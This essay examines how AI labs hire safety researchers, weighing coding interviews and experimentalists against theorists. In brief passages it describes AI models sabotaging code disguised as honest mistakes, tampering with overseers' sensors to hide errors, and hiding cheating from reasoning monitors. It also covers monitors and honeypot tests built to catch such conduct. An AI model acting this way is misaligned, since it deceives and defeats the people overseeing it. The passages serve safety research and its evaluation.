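According to its guide, OpenAI looks for well-designed solutions, high-quality code, optimal performance and good test coverage in engineers' work. A coding agent can now produce much of this. The guide is undated and may be old, since the deep learning textbook and the introduction to reinforcement learning it recommends both predate GPT-3. It doesn't mention AI tools, so applicants have to ask their recruiter what they can use.

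In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) published advice from its head of recruiting, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who encouraged applicants to practise with ChatGPT's voice mode and said the company cared less about a correct answer than about how they reached it. Candidates may have had a different experience. Harvard's *How to get and ace interviews at OpenAI* (2025), which reproduces advice from a career-coaching firm, warned that the questions were very hard, concerned general software more than machine learning, and counted for more than research did. The firm offers a guide to technical interviews, so it has some reason to make them sound frightening. Its advice didn't discuss safety jobs separately.

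In October 2026, OpenAI began testing judgement more directly by piloting a "mission interview", in which an interviewer from a different team asked how candidates weigh trade-offs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates*). OpenAI said there was no right answer and that it welcomed disagreement. The pilot started with marketing and human resources and did not yet include researchers.

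### How much of the code do agents write?

On 22 April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generated 75% of all new code at the company, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. This is the broadest figure in these sources, but it covers all of Google, and the share for its safety researchers may be much higher or lower.

OpenAI's figures measure different things. In March 2026, LeadDev's *OpenAI says “there are easily 1,000x engineers now”* reported that Codex generated more than 90% of the code for its own application. By June, 98% of OpenAI's employees were using Codex agents, according to Constantin's *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, counted tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces, and found that the median OpenAI researcher generated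 more than 50 times as many in June 2026 as in November 2025. Researchers clearly changed how they worked, but they can't have become 50 times as productive, because agents also produce tokens on attempts that fail.

A high share of AI-written code doesn't mean that the same share of the job has gone. Suppose a research engineer spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours deciding what to test, reading results and talking to colleagues. If an agent takes over 90% of the coding, she has 2 hours of it left. The other tasks then make up

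20 / (2 + 20) ≈ 91%

of her remaining work, compared with half before. In practice the figure would be lower, since she also has to check the agent's code. At an OpenAI event in December 2025, the speakers stressed that people remained accountable for every line, according to Nicholson (2025), in *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor*. But if the other tasks are most of the job, an interview that tests only coding misses most of it.

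### Which skills are still worth testing?

Coding agents have made some skills less scarce, including remembering syntax, writing standard components and turning a clear description into a working program. This probably weakens both tests that the labs' staff proposed in 2021 and 2022. An agent could fix many of the library bugs that Jones had in mind and write most of the code to reproduce a typical paper, so passing either test today would show much less about an applicant's own ability.

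Even finding bugs is becoming less valuable as a human skill. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said in a podcast interview that OpenAI's models were better than people at reviewing code, and that an automatic security check could block any pull request at the company. He thought people should instead discuss what a change was for and whether it was worth making. According to *Codex主管Tibo*, 龙's Chinese account of the interview, he had found that people who did well at OpenAI could quickly understand an unfamiliar system. He also valued the ability to say clearly what a program should do, and good taste in how to divide it into parts.

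Hume's similar list for his own team includes difficult debugging, designing systems, and working out how to check that they are correct. Neither man was describing safety research, but an invented interview task shows how the same skills might matter there.

A candidate has an hour to build a monitor that detects when a model has sabotaged a program. Her coding agent writes the monitor, tests it on 1,000 programs and reports that it is right 97% of the time. The code has no bugs, but only 30 of the programs contain sabotage, so a monitor that called every program safe would also be right 97% of the time. When she asks for the details, she learns that hers missed 24 of the 30 and raised 6 false alarms.

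A good agent might point this out without being asked, but it is less likely to question the experiment itself. Suppose the 30 sabotaged programs came from a model that was told to add something harmful and did so without trying to hide it. Sabotage written to escape notice would look different, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the monitor could catch it. The candidate might spend her remaining time getting a second model to write sabotage that looks like an honest mistake. That choice depends on knowing what the monitor is for, and an interviewer would learn more about her from it than from the code.

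None of the three companies has published a safety interview like this. Their postings only suggest that they test for such judgement. In one from 2026, for example, OpenAI wrote about people who can turn an ambiguous question into an experiment and decide what the evidence supports.

Judgement is also slow to test. Hume wrote that the skills his team still needed were hard to assess objectively "without a lot of time or common context". A work trial, in which an applicant does the job for a few days or weeks before the company decides, would provide both, but Anthropic doesn't mention one on its careers page. Its four-month fellowship comes closest. Mentors can watch someone choose an experiment, get a surprising result and decide whether to believe it.

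## Why did the labs want engineers, and whom might that exclude?

The labs wanted engineers because they planned to make AI safe largely by running experiments on large models, and those experiments need a lot of complicated software. Critics argue that people hired to run experiments will study questions that experiments can answer, which may not be the most important ones. In interviews, safety teams said they were short of experimenters in 2024 and of senior researchers with good judgement by late 2025. Nobody outside the labs knows how many strong theorists they turned away.

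### Experiments on real models

Andy Jones of Anthropic gave the fullest argument for hiring engineers in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, where he also proposed the pull-request test. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had done surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks. Jones thought it plausible that it already had some of the problems that would make future systems dangerous, and that solving them there would help to solve them later. Researchers who had only been able to predict what might go wrong could now run tests, but few people in AI safety had learned to build the software those tests needed.

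He added that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were both engineers, and that the new hire his colleagues were most excited about was an engineer who built computing clusters for academics as a hobby.

The argument depends heavily on the word "plausible". If the worst problems appear only in much stronger systems, experiments on a model like GPT-3 will miss them, however good the engineers are. Jones accepted that experiments "are not and should never be the entirety of the field". He was also describing a shortage at Anthropic in 2021, not claiming that engineers matter more than theorists.

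Anthropic gave a broader reason in April 2024, when it told interpretability engineers in a job posting that "the highest-impact AI research will be big science". It said it worked as one team on a few large projects, not on "smaller and more specific puzzles", and that AI research had as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science. The wording was the same in an April 2026 copy of the posting.

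"Big science" usually means research in which hundreds of people share one expensive instrument, such as a particle accelerator. The comparison explains the hiring well, because an accelerator laboratory needs far more engineers and technicians than theorists. But physics needed theorists too. Peter Higgs and others predicted the Higgs boson mathematically in 1964, 48 years before experimenters found it with an accelerator. Most such theorists worked at universities, so a big-science laboratory can reasonably hire few theorists only if someone else employs them.

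OpenAI wanted engineers because each step of its alignment plan involved training or testing models. When it launched the Superalignment team in 2023, it wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it with vast amounts of computing power. The team would develop a way to train this system, search it for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the team's methods caught them. OpenAI also said it needed scientific breakthroughs, but it expected them to come from machine learning experts.

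### Was superposition an engineering problem?

Anthropic made its strongest claim about engineering in the April 2024 posting, where it called superposition (packing more concepts into a network than it has neurons) mainly an engineering challenge. Dictionary learning had already worked on a very small model, so the main job left seemed to be making it work on a large one.

Part of this forecast soon came true. That spring the team found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model customers were already using. By January 2026 Anthropic was combining features into circuits, which trace how a model gets from a question to an answer, and using them to study how models plan.

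In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well sparse autoencoders, the networks that do the dictionary learning, could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes, which need much less computation, and the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

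Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew what the method should find. The sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features, and it isn't obvious that more computing power would have recovered the rest. Artificial data may be unlike the activity of a real model, so this doesn't prove that most of Anthropic's features were wrong. But it suggests that researchers still had the conceptual problem of deciding what counts as a real feature and how to recognise one.

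In its January 2026 posting, Anthropic no longer called superposition mainly an engineering challenge. The change does little to support critics of engineering-heavy hiring, because people running experiments found the weaknesses in the method, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by becoming more practical. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards work it could check on today's models.

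### Alice, Bob and the streetlight

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues against this kind of research in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He thinks most safety researchers work on problems because they are easy, not because solving them would prevent a catastrophe.

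His main explanation is selection. Alice and Bob, two imaginary graduates, each get a few months' funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the report. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for work on AI governance. Bob works on AI debate. He produces some small results that are easy to see, though it's hard to measure whether they make humanity safer. He feels that he's making progress, and he keeps his funding.

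Wentworth also thinks people flinch from hard problems. Carol, another invented researcher, notices that a powerful AI system could tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on. If an AI system running a chemical plant altered the gauges to hide its mistakes, the overseers couldn't learn from them. Carol briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, has no idea where to start, and goes back to something easier.

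Wentworth mostly blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, not job postings. But his argument applies at least as well to employers, because a company that asks for experience in empirical AI research is asking for people like Bob.

Suppose a mathematician works on Alice's problem for two years and proves that five promising approaches can't work. She might save a safety team years of effort, but she has no experiments to put on her CV and she programs slowly, so the company hires Bob. He helps choose the team's projects and interviews the next applicants, and he naturally looks for the skills he has found useful. After a few rounds of hiring, the team may have nobody left who could tell that the mathematician's work was good. This can happen without anyone being foolish or dishonest, and while the team keeps publishing good experiments.

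How many strong conceptual thinkers a coding test excludes depends partly on how strongly conceptual and programming ability are correlated. If they're unrelated and the test passes 20% of applicants, it excludes 80% of the best conceptual thinkers. If good conceptual thinkers also tend to be good programmers, it excludes far fewer.

Wentworth's essay is weakest in claiming that most of the field is working on the wrong things. He assumes this and refers doubters to other essays. His remedy is also doubtful. He wants to recruit people with roughly the ability of a "physics postdoc", and says that a doctorate in machine learning doesn't guarantee it. Yet nine of the 24 technical staff Jones surveyed at Anthropic in 2021 had physics PhDs, and Anthropic went on to do mostly experimental safety research. Wentworth could answer that these physicists had joined a company whose direction was already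 fixed, which is partly why he wants newly recruited physicists to form a separate community.

### Does theory need practice?

One reply comes from Rohin Shah, who said in 2022 that he didn't trust abstract reasoning about AI from people with very little practical knowledge of it. For example, a theorist who has never trained a model might suggest punishing a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating. Someone with more experience would worry that the model might learn to cheat without mentioning it.

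This is a good argument for knowing some machine learning, but a much weaker one for being an excellent programmer. Shah was willing to overlook a weak coding interview. The mathematician could learn what he asked for in some months of study, but she couldn't easily acquire the years of software development experience that some later postings required.

Google DeepMind's safety team has the best claim to combine the two kinds of work. In its July 2026 hiring guide, Google DeepMind wrote that conceptual arguments about future AI tended to drive its research, because it expected that much work on current systems wouldn't apply to dangerous future ones. One example was honeypot evaluations, which give a model what looks like a chance to misbehave without being caught. The team didn't expect these tests to matter much for today's models or for superintelligence, but thought they might matter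 for the systems in between.

The team admitted that its focus on the future had probably made it late to some useful research on present models. It still required every researcher to be a fairly skilled engineer, so it evidently saw no conflict between that requirement and conceptual work.

This is evidence that engineers can pursue a research programme based on conceptual arguments, but not that a team of engineers would have come up with those arguments. Google DeepMind also presented this focus as a difference from the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the evidence doesn't justify those two labs' hiring.

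Other people defend Bob directly. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is sensible, because researchers should prefer problems they have a chance of solving. Suppose that solving the central problem of alignment is worth 100 points and solving an easier one is worth 10. A researcher has a 1% chance of solving the first and a 50% chance of solving the second:

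central problem: 0.01 × 100 = 1

easier problem: 0.5 × 10 = 5

On these numbers she should choose the easier problem. But Wentworth thinks most of the easier problems are worth almost nothing, in which case even a 1% chance of solving the central one is better. The two sides disagree more about whether results from today's models will still hold for dangerous ones than about programming. Jones's argument for engineers assumes that they will.

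It seems likely that it holds only for some problems, in which case the labs need both kinds of people. Deciding how many of each is harder. A team can't tell from its backlog of experiments, because the backlog contains only problems someone has already turned into experiments.

### What the teams said they lacked

The most detailed evidence on shortages comes from MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Carson Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and other experts for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which sorts researchers into three types. "Connectors" link theory to experiments and come up with new research directions. "Iterators" are strong experimenters who quickly test one idea after another. "Amplifiers" are good managers and communicators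 with enough technical knowledge to help a research team.

Interviewees at the big AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators with a strong machine learning background, because they had long lists of experiments to run. Nearly every job there required very good software skills, since a weaker developer could "risk drowning" in the company's code. In the comments, one of the report's authors wrote that many interviewees wanted roughly 50 Iterators and ten Amplifiers for every one or two Connectors.

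Few organisations of any kind wanted Connectors, though most would have made an exception for someone with a strong record of influential ideas. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another person with big ideas, replied that there were already plenty of such people "who don't actually have very good ideas".

The interviewees also disagreed about how to find good Connectors. A few thought scores on a programming test would predict how well someone could reason about AI safety, but most thought several experts needed to talk to the person, usually over weeks. If the majority was right, a company learns very little from a coding interview about the ability Wentworth cares about.

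The study is biased because it asked existing organisations. One commenter said that asking them how many Connectors they needed was like "asking a company how many CEOs they want". Most small organisations had formed around one founder's idea and wanted people to carry it out. Theorists also had few options outside the labs. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals on established topics, and only universities rated Connectors more highly. The study concluded that there were few openings for purely theoretical safety research.

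A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disagreed with the study for a different reason. The commenter thought it undervalued research engineers, and said the search for features in Claude 3 Sonnet would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without them. The team's most important vacancy was for a manager.

Barnes (2025) reported a very different list of shortages in the survey *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*. Employers struggled most to find chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Neither engineers nor theorists were on the list. However, the 38 respondents ran many kinds of organisation, including some that worked on policy, so the survey is weak evidence about research teams at the three companies.

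In the last quarter of 2025, MATS held 23 more interviews and extended the study to policy and governance jobs. Technical teams still preferred Iterators, but their main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others. The skill they found most important and hardest to develop was "research taste", the ability to choose promising projects and drop poor ones without constant guidance. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work.

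The change is notable, but the two studies asked different people, and the second was a summary of impressions, not a count. If the prediction is right, the labs will soon want more of the people they showed little interest in during 2024. John Teichman, who did the interviews, wrote that labs were already looking for something like a mixture of Connector and Iterator. The mathematician would still have to learn to run experiments, as would many other applicants, but coding agents could do much of the programming for her.

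The shortage of supervisors may exclude people for reasons unrelated to coding. Teams that can't train newcomers choose people who can work alone, and they trust recommendations from researchers they know over qualifications, interviews or even publications. Teichman quoted the complaint that "every professor says their students are brilliant". A theorist who has worked outside the AI safety community may therefore lose to a less able applicant who spent three months with a well-known mentor.

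*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the published evidence, describes how hard it is to get those three months. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and selection is imprecise enough that they probably reject many promising people for fairly random reasons. Like MATS, the review found that senior researchers are scarce and junior ones plentiful. It relies partly on the MATS interviews, but it reports that research by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, also confirmed the need for senior researchers.

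### Which came first, the posting or the plan?

Job requirements may have pushed the labs towards experimental research, or the labs may have chosen experimental research and then written requirements to suit it. At Anthropic, the research direction mostly came first. The company said in its postings that its research continued work its staff had done before joining, including GPT-3, the study of circuits in neural networks and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so it had a direction before it advertised any jobs. In its 2024 interpretability posting, Anthropic also cited its October 2023 paper as the reason it wanted engineers.

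OpenAI likewise used a single document to announce the Superalignment plan and invite applications. Wentworth suggests a more cynical way a plan can come first. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build AGI but also needs a safety strategy. One adviser says that alignment is extremely hard and can't be combined with racing. Another's views leave a little more room for racing, so the chief executive adopts those. Wentworth offers no evidence that this happened anywhere, but if it did, rewriting the job requirements would change very little.

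Some evidence suggests that new staff change the research too. Google DeepMind wrote in 2026 that hiring excellent people and adapting the team to them was still its "main organizing principle for hiring". In 2022, its Alignment Team let researchers propose their own projects. Under either arrangement, the people who passed the interviews partly determined what the team studied. But Google DeepMind also said it described its research approach in the guide mainly to attract people who liked that approach, which would tend to keep the research as it was.

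The labs' preferences can also affect who gets trained. After the 2024 interviews, yams and colleagues concluded that MATS should favour Iterators when selecting applicants, partly because they were easier to place in existing labs. They had noticed that many aspiring Connectors were applying. If training programmes follow the labs' preferences, the labs will later see fewer theorists among their applicants and could truthfully say that few good ones apply. MATS still planned to support Connectors by giving them more time and contact with experts, and by not judging them too much on their early results.

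Both causes probably operated, and the postings alone can't show which was stronger. The table lists evidence that could help to separate them.

| Evidence | If job requirements narrowed the research | If the research plan came first |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events on one team | New kinds of people join, then the topics change | The topics change, then the requirements |
| Records of rejected applicants | Many strong theorists fail only on coding or experimental experience | Few fail for that reason alone |
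| A team that relaxes its coding requirement | More theorists join and the topics shift | The topics stay much the same |

The companies could check the first two from their own records, although they would also need to see what the rejected theorists did next. The labs lost little if most of those theorists produced little of value over the following five years, but the loss was serious if several solved problems that the labs later needed to solve. This comparison would be imperfect, because a theorist might have achieved more with a lab's money and colleagues than she did alone.

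Google DeepMind may already be running something like the third test by allowing coding agents in its engineering interviews. If poor programming kept conceptual researchers out, more of them should now get in. Anthropic stopped requiring research experience from interpretability engineers in March 2026, but that is a less useful test because the company changed the engineers' duties at the same time.

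Company records would still omit people who read a posting but didn't apply. A mathematician may close the page when she sees a request for experience of empirical AI research, and the company wouldn't know she was interested. Researchers could survey alignment theorists at universities about which postings they read, whether they applied, and what discouraged them. No published study seems to have done this.
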